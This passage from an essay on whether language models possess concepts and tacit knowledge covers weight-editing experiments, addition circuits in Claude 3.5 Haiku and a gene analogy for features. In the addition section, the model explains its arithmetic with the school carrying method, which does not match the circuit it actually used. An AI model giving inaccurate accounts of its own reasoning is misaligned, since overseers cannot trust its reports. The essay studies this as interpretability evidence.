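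Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, since a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition, requiring only that similar inputs have nearby representations. For the second condition, she relies on experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to paraphrased questions, while its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same.

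This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not have located where the model stores the fact. Work on the reversal curse showed that edits of this kind don't carry over to reversed questions, whereas someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it among Rome's landmarks. Budding herself notes that tacit knowledge may have no conceptual content and may not amount to belief, partly because beliefs can be used in a wider range of contexts.

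### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how much the levels can differ. When the model adds 36 and 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One set combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other handles last digits, and includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

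When the model was asked how it got this answer, it gave the method that children learn at school. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

| | In the circuit | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | yes | yes |
| the sum is near 92 | yes | no |
| carry the 1 | no sign of it | yes |

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. The school method that it describes is therefore a valid way to add, but a poor account of what happened inside the model.

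If anything here has the concept CARRYING, it is the model or the assistant the model plays. The evidence would be that it can explain carrying, use it in written working and spot someone else's mistake. No feature in the circuit stands for carrying, so a researcher who looked only there would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a good example of tacit knowledge. It was also active on a table of astronomical observations, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, it helped the model add 36 to 1959 and predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same mechanism therefore operates in cases that look completely different, as Davies's second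 condition requires.

It is less clear whether this feature is subdoxastic. The model didn't mention its approximate calculation, and it doesn't seem able to report how its features work. But it can use the results of these calculations in its reasoning. When the model worked out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9", but other features detected that another step remained, and the model used the 9 to reach 27. Similarly, a person can see that a ball is close without knowing how her visual system worked that out.

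The same example makes it hard to identify ADDITION with any particular feature. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and proposes that they add by manipulating the helix. If ADDITION were the internal method, these models and Claude would have different concepts of addition even if they agreed about every sum. It seems more natural to say that they share the concept and add in different ways.

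### From a feature to a concept

Someone who wants to connect the levels could argue as follows:

1. A model has a systematic range of abilities concerning Texas.
2. A "Texas" feature explains these abilities.
3. So the model possesses the concept TEXAS.

*Representation in Large Language Models* (Yetman, 2024) gives the second premise some support, since it treats subpersonal representations as key to explaining performance that is robust, systematic and flexible. But the paper doesn't draw the conclusion, and the plural rule shows why it doesn't follow. The rule explains a systematic ability, since speakers can apply it to any new noun, yet they may have no concept of what the rule represents.

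The obvious repair is to require abilities to think and reason about Texas, such as inferring that a city there is in the United States, or supposing that Texas were a separate country. This excludes the plural rule, because the speaker can't use it to reason about vocal cords. But a critic can then object that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. If the model can reason about Texas in these ways, it has the concept on any view that identifies concepts with abilities, regardless of what explains those abilities. The feature would only be evidence, useful mainly for ruling out a memorised table.

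Defenders of features can answer with an analogy from biology. Biologists used the word "gene" for whatever explained patterns of inheritance long before they knew what genes were made of. When they discovered the role of DNA, they concluded that genes were made of it, not that it was merely evidence for genes. Similarly, if TEXAS is whatever internal representation explains a model's ability to think about Texas, then finding that representation would be finding the concept. This also answers the problem raised by addition, since different things could play the same role in different models.

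The analogy works only if something in the model plays the whole role, and no single feature did in the Dallas circuit. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms usually contain smaller mechanisms, and that no single level is the real one. A neuron's firing, for example, depends on channels opening and closing in its membrane. The part of a model that plays the role of TEXAS could therefore be larger than an SAE feature and have features as its components. A "Texas" feature would then be part of the concept and evidence for the rest of it.
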